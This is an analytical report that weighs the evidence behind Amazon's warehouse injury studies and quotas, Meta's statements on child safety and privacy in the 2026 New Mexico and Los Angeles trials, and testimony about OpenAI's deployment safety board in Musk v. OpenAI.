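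Amazon responds that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, and that the vast majority of workers meet them. The numbers do change, so "no fixed quotas" is accurate, but it is misleading because a worker who falls too far below a changing number can still lose their job. Amazon's broader denials of 2022 and 2023 were false in the ordinary sense of the words.

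However, the posted rates may overstate what workers must do to keep their jobs. In October 2020, the automated write-ups went only to people working at less than half the expected rate. The committee's staff did not know whether that restriction still applied.

### Project Soteria

Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including staffing levels, the weight employees lifted, order volume and disciplinary write-ups.

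The variables most strongly correlated with injuries included the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal were responsible. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

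That March, Amazon had stopped monitoring rates, paused write-ups for slow work and, until May, allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team concluded that the pause in write-ups had helped reduce injuries and proposed keeping the pause while it continued its research. It made further proposals over the next two years.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep the pause in write-ups for slow work (2020) | Leadership rejected it |
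| Test more flexible time off at some sites (2020) | Leadership apparently rejected it |
| Write up the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5% (August 2020) | Amazon did so from October 2020, then went back to 5% |
| Move pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift (2021) | A pilot at one warehouse halved musculoskeletal injuries; the committee saw no evidence that Amazon made the scheme permanent |
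| Add 10 to 15 seconds before each robot brings a worker a new container (2022) | Amazon dropped the planned pilot |

The team recorded the reason for the first rejections in August 2020. Leaders wanted recommendations that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. In the same document, the team described an "injury-productivity trade-off" and looked for the fastest pace that would not increase injuries. For pickers, who take items out of storage containers, the team calculated that the rate could rise from 282 items an hour to 341. But to keep injuries constant, Amazon would also have had to hire to full staffing, allow over 600% more unpaid time off and issue many more write-ups.

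Soteria is better evidence of what Amazon's leaders heard than of what causes injuries. The pandemic changed many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one policy. The link between write-ups and injuries could also exist because workers already in pain slow down, get written up and report the injury later.

### The second team and "frailty"

In April 2022 Heather MacDougall, Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety, asked Core AI, another internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Soteria. In July, after Soteria presented its proposal to slow the robots, leaders asked Core AI for an independent analysis of the data.

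Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers had less "intrinsic skill" and more "frailty", which it defined as an "intrinsic likelihood of injury".

The Senate staff accused Core AI of blaming workers for their injuries. Statisticians use "frailty" as a technical term for differences in risk between individuals that the data do not explain, so Core AI's use of the word may have been less harsh than it sounds. More importantly, comparing fast workers with slow ones does not answer Soteria's question. If stronger people work faster and get hurt less often, the fast workers will have fewer injuries even if everyone would be safer at a slower pace.

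Core AI acknowledged related gaps in its report. It could not follow individual workers over time, so it could not tell whether some were slow because they were already injured. It also had no data on the rates Amazon expected of each worker, and noted that people with high targets might rush and hurt themselves.

Amazon abandoned the robot pilot on Core AI's advice. It instead tested holding safety meetings for new employees every two weeks rather than every four, and concluded that this reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

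Amazon's spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, described this as ordinary scientific review, in which one team looked for a causal link and another found its work invalid (ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*). Some of the criticism was sound. Austin Nichols, a Core AI economist, testified in 2023 that Soteria had not controlled for other factors that could explain its results. But Amazon had turned down Soteria's first proposals two years before the audit, and the document from that time mentions productivity and delivery times but no statistical problems. Core AI's report also covered only the proposal to slow the robots.

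A third internal study, from 2022, found "a strong correlation between injury and productivity metrics" at one type of robotic warehouse, but weak or no correlation at several other types of site. An Amazon witness criticised this study too, for leaving out other possible causes.

### Project Elderwand

In Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, an Amazon team estimated how many times pickers in robotic warehouses could repeat the same movement before the cumulative pressure on their lower backs became excessive. The team set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 per shift, and at some sites they exceeded 3,000.

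The team predicted that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons) by 19.1%. That forecast looks too precise. Cutting picks from 2,398 to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction, so the team appears to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The team also reported that each additional 100 items raised the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce injuries by only about 3% to 4%.

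To enforce the limit, the team proposed adapting software that already prompted workers every hour to stretch or breathe for thirty seconds. The new version would stop assigning tasks to anyone working too fast. Amazon approved a preliminary trial to see how this would affect operations. According to the project document, the trial was "too small to statistically validate the impact" on injuries.

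Amazon did not adopt the limit. In its reply to the Senate report, the company said the pilot had shown that "the intervention was ineffective". But an Amazon witness in the Washington case explained that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, so the pilot did not establish whether fewer picks would mean fewer injuries. Amazon could have lowered the expected rates instead. Several pickers told the committee that their expected rate was 350 an hour.

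### First-aid records and the recorded rate

All the rates above depend on Amazon recording its injuries correctly. The company also keeps an internal "total injury rate", which includes minor injuries that it does not have to report. A graph in a Soteria document from October 2020 shows that this rate was far higher than the recordable rate in 2019 and 2020.

Some gap between total and recorded injuries is normal, since a small cut that needs only a plaster is not recordable. The Senate staff suspected that Amazon's on-site first-aid centres, formerly called AMCARE, widened this gap by treating injuries that called for a doctor. Under OSHA's guidance, repeated treatment of the same injury counts as medical care, even if each visit involves only ice or painkillers. At a Texas warehouse, OSHA found that Amazon had listed only 7% of 476 injuries as recordable, and that more than half of the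 injured workers had visited the centre at least twice. At a New York site, inspectors found 11 injuries missing from the official log over a month and a half.

Former safety and first-aid staff described pressure to keep injury numbers down. One safety specialist told the committee, "We were supposed to do everything in our power" to keep workers from seeing a doctor. An internal slide from 2022 appears to advise putting injured workers on light duty only on the day of the injury. Light duty limited to that day does not by itself make an injury recordable.

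Amazon called the total injury rate "a red herring" and described OSHA's findings as small clerical errors. It said the centres provide only first aid and that employees may seek outside care at any time. The Senate staff counted record-keeping violations at 20 or more sites since 2022. That is many for clerical errors, but it does not show how many injuries are missing nationally. Finding out would require checking a random sample of first-aid cases against the recording rules. Other employers undercount injuries too, so correcting everyone's figures might not change Amazon's position relative to the industry.

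### The rest of Amazon's reply

Amazon's main objection was that the staff had the relationship between speed and injuries backwards, because over five years its deliveries had become faster while its injury rate had fallen. It attributed the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. That is plausible, but the internal studies were about how many items a worker handles in an hour, which can change independently of delivery speed.

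The company also said that injuries requiring time off had fallen by 75% since 2019. This decline is larger than that in the overall rate, and the Senate staff did not dispute it. Part of the decline could come from giving injured workers light duties instead of time off. Amazon listed other changes, including adjustable workstations and software that directs workers to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which it said reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%.

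Amazon called Soteria outdated and unsound, and said it had "never used" the document. But Amazon lowered the threshold for write-ups to 3% two months after Soteria recommended doing so, which is hard to reconcile with that denial.

Amazon described the workers' accounts as "unverified anecdotes" from 0.018% of its US workforce. It said many of the stories were hard to check because the witnesses were anonymous, and that it had acted on more than 200,000 pieces of safety feedback from employees in 2023. Glenn Spencer of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also objected that the staff treated the interviews as verified facts.

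These 135 people volunteered, and workers with bad experiences had more reason to do so. This matters more than the small percentage they represent, since a random sample of the same size would estimate the share of workers with a given complaint to within about eight percentage points. The volunteers' accounts are good evidence that certain practices exist, especially where a photograph or company document supports them, but poor evidence of how common the practices are.

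The report also came from the majority party's staff alone. Sanders had called the warehouses "uniquely dangerous" in the letter that opened the investigation, before the committee had gathered its evidence. The summary overstates the findings in places. It states that Amazon made no policy changes in response to Soteria, although the full text describes the temporary change to the write-up threshold.

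### The Washington State trial

Washington's Department of Labor and Industries issued four citations to Amazon in 2021 and 2022, over warehouses in DuPont and Kent and a delivery station in Sumner. The department alleged that repetitive movements and a fast pace put workers at risk of injury. The first three citations carried fines of $7,000 each. The department classed the violation in the fourth, at Kent, as "willful", meaning that Amazon knew of the hazard and did nothing, and fined the company $60,000.

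A doctor and an occupational health expert had inspected the Kent warehouse for the department in December 2021. They needed a court order because Amazon at first refused to let them put electronic monitors on workers. Over three days they watched more than 50 employees perform 12 tasks and found hazards in almost every task. About 40% of the workers surveyed said they had felt pain in the previous week, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. The inspectors approached these workers at the site, so the survey is less prone to selection bias than the Senate's interviews.

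The department had no specific ergonomics rule to enforce, because Congress had repealed the federal standard in 2001 and Washington State had none, as The New Republic's *Amazon Warehouses Are Relentless, Dangerous Workplaces* explained. It therefore had to prove that Amazon had broken its general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards.

Amazon appealed to the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, and hearings began in July 2023. A year later Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four citations. He found that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking the high injury rates to specific jobs, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). Amazon says he also ruled that the department had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous.

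The department asked the full board to review the decision, arguing that injury levels in its earlier cases had been far below Amazon's. The board refused in October 2024 without giving detailed reasons. Regulators were appealing to the state superior court in December 2024, ABC News reported. The court could decide the case again on the same trial record.

### Why the judge and the committee disagreed

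Pfeifer had to decide whether particular jobs at three sites were hazardous, and the department had to prove that they were. A high injury rate across a company does not show which task is causing the injuries. The Senate staff examined Amazon as a whole and had no formal standard of proof to meet.

The judge also heard arguments against the studies. Witnesses from both sides testified and faced questions, including Nichols on the flaws in Soteria. Amazon's lawyers did not question any of the committee's worker witnesses, and the committee's staff could not check the results of Soteria or Core AI because they lacked the data.

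For these reasons, the ruling deserves more weight than the Senate report in judging whether the department proved its case at DuPont, Kent and Sumner. The ruling does not establish that the pace of work there was safe, just as the coal operators' victory did not establish that their dust samples were accurate. It also does not settle the other two claims, because Amazon's national injury rates come from its own filings, and the whiteboards and write-ups exist regardless of what caused the injuries.

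The documents remain the best evidence of why Amazon's leaders rejected Soteria's first proposals. No one has yet shown whether a slower pace would prevent many injuries. The abandoned robot pilot could have helped answer that, particularly if Amazon had slowed the robots at randomly chosen sites and compared injuries there with injuries at other sites.

### Federal settlement and later investigations

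OSHA opened its own investigation in 2022 and issued ten ergonomic citations. It withdrew nine of them in a December 2024 settlement. Amazon accepted the tenth, which concerned the handling of televisions at an Illinois warehouse, and agreed to continue its existing ergonomics programme at all its sites. OSHA also withdrew a citation alleging that first-aid staff in New York had failed to refer injured workers to doctors. Because the settlement was a compromise, it is weak evidence for either side.

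According to Sanders's 2023 letter, federal prosecutors in Manhattan were investigating whether Amazon had misrepresented the scope of its workplace injuries. That was closer to the Senate's question. Washington State, meanwhile, issued another "willful" citation, this one over a warehouse in Spokane, and Amazon said it would appeal (The Columbian).

The dispute over quotas has moved to New York, where state law requires warehouses to disclose them. Irizarry Aponte reported in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that the state's labor department told unions and other groups on November 3, 2026, that it was investigating JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers. One worker complained that supervisors had asked for 150 items an hour while managers wrote to each other that 250 was the "new normal". The worker also said nobody had given the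 staff either number in writing. Amazon said it complies with the law and does not use "fixed quotas".

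## Meta's statements on child safety and privacy

Some internal research from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, leaked in 2021, and lawyers later obtained much more through discovery. In 2026 three juries saw evidence from the company's internal records. Two of the trials, in Santa Fe, New Mexico, examined whether Meta's public statements were true. The third, in Los Angeles, was about how Instagram and YouTube work.

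| Case | Who decided, and when | Main question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury, March 24 | Did Meta mislead the public and take unfair advantage of children? | $375 million |
| Los Angeles, one young user | Jury, March 25 | Did the design of Instagram and YouTube harm her? | $6 million |
| New Mexico, child safety | Judge, August 6 | Are Facebook and Instagram a public nuisance? | $567 million and changes to both platforms |
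| New Mexico, privacy | Jury, September 25; judge, October 21 | Which of 29 statements were false or misleading? | $25 billion |

### The Haugen documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages from the company's internal network before leaving in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on them that September, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5.

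The best-known page was a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The slide overstated the survey's finding, which covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Most of those girls said Instagram helped or made no difference. The survey also relied on the girls' own judgments of how Instagram affected them, which people cannot make reliably.

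Other documents allowed a clearer test of the company's claims. Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found more than 90% before any user complained. An internal estimate was that Facebook removed only 3% to 5% of all hate speech. Both figures can be right. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 50, 47 of which its software found before any complaint, the public figure is 94% and the internal one is 5%. Anyone who took the public figure to mean that Facebook caught nearly all hate speech would be badly wrong.

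### Three statements about children's safety

New Mexico sued Meta over child safety in December 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the company presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts. A general claim of safety is hard to test, but Meta also made more specific statements. Judge Bryan Biedscheid described much of the internal evidence in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

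Meta's regular enforcement reports estimate "prevalence", the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. In November 2021 the company estimated that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram. In an internal survey that year, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, described the survey to a Senate subcommittee in 2023.

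The two figures cover different harms and use different units, so they do not contradict each other. But a tiny share of views can affect many people. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week and five in 10,000 are bullying, the chance of seeing at least one is about 39%, assuming the bullying posts are spread evenly. The prevalence figures may therefore be accurate but mislead readers about what a teenager is likely to experience. Biedscheid found that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. The reports were also hard to find, with no direct link from Meta's home page.

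In July 2021, Instagram also said it would stop showing young people's accounts to adults who had behaved suspiciously. Meta had found in internal tests in June 2019 that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules.

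These records show that Meta knew of the problem, but they predate the announcement, so they cannot show that the new safeguard failed. The 26% figure also cannot show how far the software favoured groomers, because the court's order does not give the share for ordinary adults. However, after hearing evidence up to May 2026, the judge found that Meta's software recommended vulnerable children's accounts to predators when it predicted that this would increase engagement. He also credited the company with significant improvements during the lawsuit.

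The third statement came from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who told senators in December 2021 that he did not believe research suggested its products were addictive. Several witnesses in New Mexico described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". In August 2022, an internal presentation reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

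Mosseri's words were not plainly false, because "addictive-like" and "problematic use" are weaker terms than a diagnosis of addiction. But senators would not have guessed from what he said that the company's staff had used such a label three years earlier.

### Undercover accounts and former employees

State investigators also tested the platforms from outside. They created decoy accounts posing as children aged 14 and younger and found that the platforms directed explicit material to underage users, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case*. In this kind of test, an investigator opens an account with a child's age, uses it, and records what the software recommends and which adults make contact. The test requires no company records, so Meta cannot object that someone has quoted a document out of context.

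A few decoy accounts can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails for real children. Recommendation software also responds to what a user looks at, so an investigator who clicks on sexual material will see more of it. A stronger test would fix the clicks in advance and repeat them on accounts with adult ages, to see whether the child's age makes a difference.

*C4D and the Courts*, by the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, says the state modelled its methods on tests the group ran with the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024. This can be true only of later rounds of testing, because the state already had decoy accounts when it sued in 2023.

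Béjar led a team responsible for protecting Facebook users from 2009 to 2015, and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He told the jury that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, and that if someone's interest was little girls, "it will be really good at connecting you with little girls." The 2019 tests support this. Béjar also has evidence about what Meta's executives knew. On the day of Haugen's testimony, he emailed his concerns and survey findings to Mosseri, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg.

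Brian Boland, a vice president who left in 2020 after about eleven years, testified that he did not believe safety had been a priority for Zuckerberg or Sandberg. In October 2021, Zuckerberg had publicly denied that the company put profit ahead of safety. Boland had worked with senior leaders, but his job was in advertising and partnerships. His testimony is an informed opinion about priorities, but it is much weaker evidence than Béjar's about any particular safeguard.

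Neither the former employees nor the outside experts were entirely independent of advocacy groups. Béjar is a fellow at Cybersecurity for Democracy, which campaigns for safer platforms, and its co-director, Damon McCoy, testified for the state about Meta's internal research.

### The March verdict and the August order

Meta's lawyers argued that the company disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful material, but admitted that some got through, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience.

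Biedscheid had told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) explains the sum:

37,500 users × 2 counts × $5,000 = $375 million

The state had wanted the jury to count all 207,800 teenagers who used the platforms each month, which would have brought the penalty to just over $2 billion. The jurors did not explain how they reached 37,500, about 18% of the state's figure. The total does not indicate which statements they considered misleading.

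Biedscheid then held a separate trial without a jury on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. In August he ruled that they were. In addition to the jury's penalty, he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. He cut the state's proposed programme from fifteen years to five and reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility.

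For five years, Meta must also change how Facebook and Instagram treat users under 18 in New Mexico:

- It must limit their combined use of the two platforms to 90 hours a month.
- It must stop most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- It must not recommend their accounts to adults they have no connection with.
- It must prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with them.
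- It must show them a screen at least once a week with links to safety information.

The order does not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or the recommendation algorithms. Biedscheid thought restricting them would probably conflict with free speech protections and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He also refused to appoint an independent monitor, because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure. Meta must instead report on its own compliance twice a year, so checking that compliance will again depend partly on what the company says about itself.

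### The Los Angeles verdict

A Los Angeles jury reached its verdict against Meta and YouTube a day after the first verdict in Santa Fe. The plaintiff, known in court papers as K.G.M., said the platforms had damaged her mental health. According to Boondoggle's *Why New Mexico's Win Over Meta Is a Big Deal*, the jury agreed that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts.

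The Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* reported that many of the same experts testified in both trials. But the Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies had designed their products to addict children and failed to warn families. It could have found for K.G.M. even if all of Meta's public statements had been accurate. The verdict is therefore evidence about the products and their effect on one person, but it does not establish that a particular public statement was false.

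### Statement by statement in the privacy trial

New Mexico's other case concerned what Facebook had said about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The state sued in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their friends. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but it exposed the data of some 87 million, including nearly 350,000 New Mexicans. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, then used the data to target election advertising.

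This jury considered the company's statements one at a time. KANW's *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state* (2026) reports that the state won on 31 of the 34 questions on the verdict form. Some questions overlapped, and the state's lawyer counted 26 successful claims out of 29 statements. Salvatore (2026) described the result as 26 wilful lies, which is slightly too strong because the jury's finding covered misleading statements as well as false ones.

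The statements fell into five groups, according to *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026): users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the rules, and the investigation Facebook promised after the scandal. The state failed to prove its case on three statements: one about removing graphic violence and fake COVID cures, one about fact-checking, and one about removing posts that promoted hate crimes or terrorism after the 2017 attack in Charlottesville.

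The case included a 2010 statement by Zuckerberg: "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone." Meta maintains that this is accurate because advertisers learn only the demographics of the people their ads reach. But a company can profit from personal data without handing it over for money, and many users would have understood the promise more broadly.

The promise to investigate was easier to check because Facebook had committed to specific actions, which were to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who misused data and notify everyone affected. Its lawyer told the jury that it had spent millions on the investigation and banned about 120 developers responsible for some 80,000 apps. But the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that the court found Facebook had committed to telling users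 when an app misused their data and deliberately did not. If both accounts are right, the company did much of the investigation but failed to notify users.

### How the violations became $25 billion

The September jury counted 43,899,720 violations by multiplying the number of misleading statements by the number of New Mexicans who might have encountered them, according to CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. The state has about 2.1 million residents. Counting all of them for all 26 statements would have produced about 54.6 million violations, so the jury must have used a smaller audience for some statements.

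The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, or about $219.5 billion in total. The state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta said the court should award no more than about $3.4 billion. Judge Francis Mathew wrote that state law would justify a penalty of more than $219 billion but reduced it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation.

The method of counting made a large difference. The March jury had counted only young people who would not have used the platforms if they had been well informed. If the September jury had counted each of the state's 1.4 million active Facebook users once, the maximum would have been $7 billion.

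Meta's lawyer, Matt Nicholson, objected that the jury had not found that anyone in New Mexico encountered the statements or was harmed by them, Boston 25 News reported. The state argued that Facebook's public statements had deceived the entire population, including people who did not use Facebook. It is hard to accept that this was true of people who never had an account and may never have heard Zuckerberg speak, although their data could still have been at risk through friends.

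Nicholson raises a serious objection to the size of the penalty, but it does not help Meta show that its statements were true, because a statement can be false even if nobody hears it. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told CNA's reporters that counting people without proof that they saw a statement was the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University saw "a lot of duplicative counting". Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law said the size of the penalty alone does not mean a court will overturn it, because the statute allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

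Meta said it would appeal the verdict and the penalty, and its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". The company will not have to pay during the appeal, according to International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take two or three years. Meta also said it would appeal the March verdict and the August order, and by late September it had asked Biedscheid to amend his orders. The five-year period for the platform changes pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

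Most other states settled with Meta in August 2026, so they never tested their claims at trial. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* put the total at $17.1 billion, including $459.2 million for six states' claims over Cambridge Analytica.

### Selective quotation and causation

Meta's lawyers said the state had picked inflammatory lines from the company's records. *New Mexico, Facebook make opening arguments in state's latest case* (Bowling, 2026) describes a dispute over emails in which Zuckerberg and other executives appeared to argue about how honest to be about collecting and selling data. Facebook's lawyer Dane Butswinkas told the jury that "soundbites are not proof" and that the full threads showed the executives reaching agreement.

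He was right that an email thread can look very different when read to the end. But Meta had the complete threads and could show them to the jurors, which is an important advantage of a trial over a leak. The jurors also rejected three of the state's claims, so they did not accept everything its lawyers presented. Readers of a judgment are in a weaker position. Biedscheid's order cites four pages of a May 2020 presentation on teenagers that runs to at least 74 pages and draws on nearly 80 studies. Readers can't tell from those four pages whether the rest was more reassuring.

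The other part of the objection, that surveys and employees' opinions cannot show that Instagram causes harm, is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the state has to prove. To show that a company misled the public about what it knew, the state needs evidence of that knowledge, and an internal survey can provide it even if the survey's method is poor. The nuisance ruling did require proof that the platforms contributed to harm, and for this Biedscheid relied mainly on outside experts.

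One of them, Zachary Ward, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. After adjusting for other possible causes covered by the survey, he estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. But a survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. Another expert, Jean Twenge, cited studies that followed teenagers over time, and experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and depressed.

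Three experts for Meta testified that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media harms mental health. Judge Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive. He and the experts were partly answering different questions, since a civil court does not need definitive proof. The larger gap in the evidence is between showing that social media causes harm and showing that Meta does. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok. To connect the harm to Meta, the judge gave weight to school officials who said Instagram caused them the most trouble. Their testimony is useful for understanding schools, but it is weak evidence of how much depression Instagram causes.

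### Whether such verdicts discourage research

Critics of the verdicts worry that they will lead companies to stop studying harm, since a company that never surveys its users has no embarrassing results to hand over. AI developers, some of which also face lawsuits, have the same incentive.

There is some evidence that Meta restricted its research after Haugen's leak. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Documents that current and former employees gave Congress showed that Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects weeks after the leak. The documents also included advice to involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect the findings, or to word results more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved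 nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

Meta could have approved that many studies and still avoided the most sensitive questions. The former employees' evidence does not show an overall decline, because nobody has published a yearly count of Meta's safety studies. That evidence also concerns only events before the 2026 verdicts, so it cannot show what effect the verdicts have had.

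A company can also have reasons other than fear of lawsuits to stop a study. In 2020, before the leak, Meta ended a project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for school districts suing Meta said the company had buried the result. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

Supporters of the verdicts can reply that Meta lost because its public statements didn't match its research, and that it could fix this by publishing the research or claiming less. This works for a company that wants to know about the harm, but one that would rather not know has little reason to investigate unless the law also requires it.

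The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design* summarises a comparison of these assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. The comparison found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their own data. For example, Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on its optional "take a break" reminders. A duty to assess risks may therefore produce little useful information if the company decides which results to include.

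Biedscheid's order requires Meta to keep open the Meta Content Library, a database for outside researchers, and university review boards will decide who may use it and for what. The library covers public posts, so researchers cannot use it to see what strangers send teenagers in private messages. To find that out without Meta's cooperation, they would have to survey teenagers or use test accounts, as New Mexico's investigators did.

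## OpenAI's safety statements in court and under subpoena

In April and May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard sworn evidence about how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, handles safety. Unlike the New Mexico jurors, who decided which of Meta's statements were false or misleading, the Oakland jurors did not have to decide whom to believe, because they found that Elon Musk had filed the case too late. In November, California sued OpenAI over its public assurances about safety, and no court has yet ruled on those assurances.

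### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and sued it in 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned its charitable goals by turning it into a for-profit company. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), he wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also had a commercial interest in the outcome because he had founded a competitor, xAI.

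Safety was a side issue at the trial. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. Testimony about safety reviews mattered mostly as evidence of whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was honest. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants could not win.

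### The deployment safety board

Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* describes OpenAI's deployment safety board as an internal group that evaluates risky releases. Citing such a board as a safeguard is misleading if executives can informally exempt a model from its review. The most specific safety testimony in the trial was about such an exemption.

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a video deposition that the jurors watched on May 6, she described three steps:

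1. Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go through the deployment safety board.
2. She checked with Jason Kwon, who was then the company's top lawyer and is now its chief strategy officer.
3. She found that Kwon's account and Altman's did not match.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

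Murati took part in both conversations, so her testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon told her different things. It is weaker evidence of what the legal department had decided, which she knew only through Kwon. It is weaker still as evidence that Altman lied, because he could have misunderstood a lawyer or spoken to a different one. A message Kwon wrote at the time would be better evidence than anyone's memory years later.

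The trial produced one contemporaneous document by Murati, a September 2022 memo to Altman. According to The Standard, she complained in it of "constant panic" and an approach of "do-everything and do it fast". The memo shows that she criticized Altman's management long before the lawsuit, but the published passages do not mention safety reviews.

Murati now runs her own AI company and could benefit if customers or investors lost confidence in OpenAI. But parts of her testimony helped Altman. She said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) quotes her as saying that her criticism was entirely about management.

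Altman allegedly made the statement privately to a colleague, so it was not a public safety claim. One disputed conversation also cannot show how often OpenAI followed its own procedure. To test a public claim that the board reviews new models, an investigator would need, for every release, the date the board approved it and the date people outside the company first used it.

### The board's doubts about Altman

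In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Murati, who became interim chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller explanation and said she feared the company would fall apart. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and Altman returned within a week.

Two of the directors at the time, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness. They knew first-hand what he told the board but relied on others for information about events among the staff. Toner testified that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had supplied the documentation behind the decision to fire Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

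Toner's account is therefore not fully independent of Murati's and can't corroborate it on the legal clearance. While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. Some of them had shared their complaints with each other in 2023, so their accounts are not fully independent either.

Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's shortcomings as a leader for more than a year. Notes made over that period would be better evidence than recollections in 2026, but someone collecting a colleague's failings will leave out the times the colleague behaved well.

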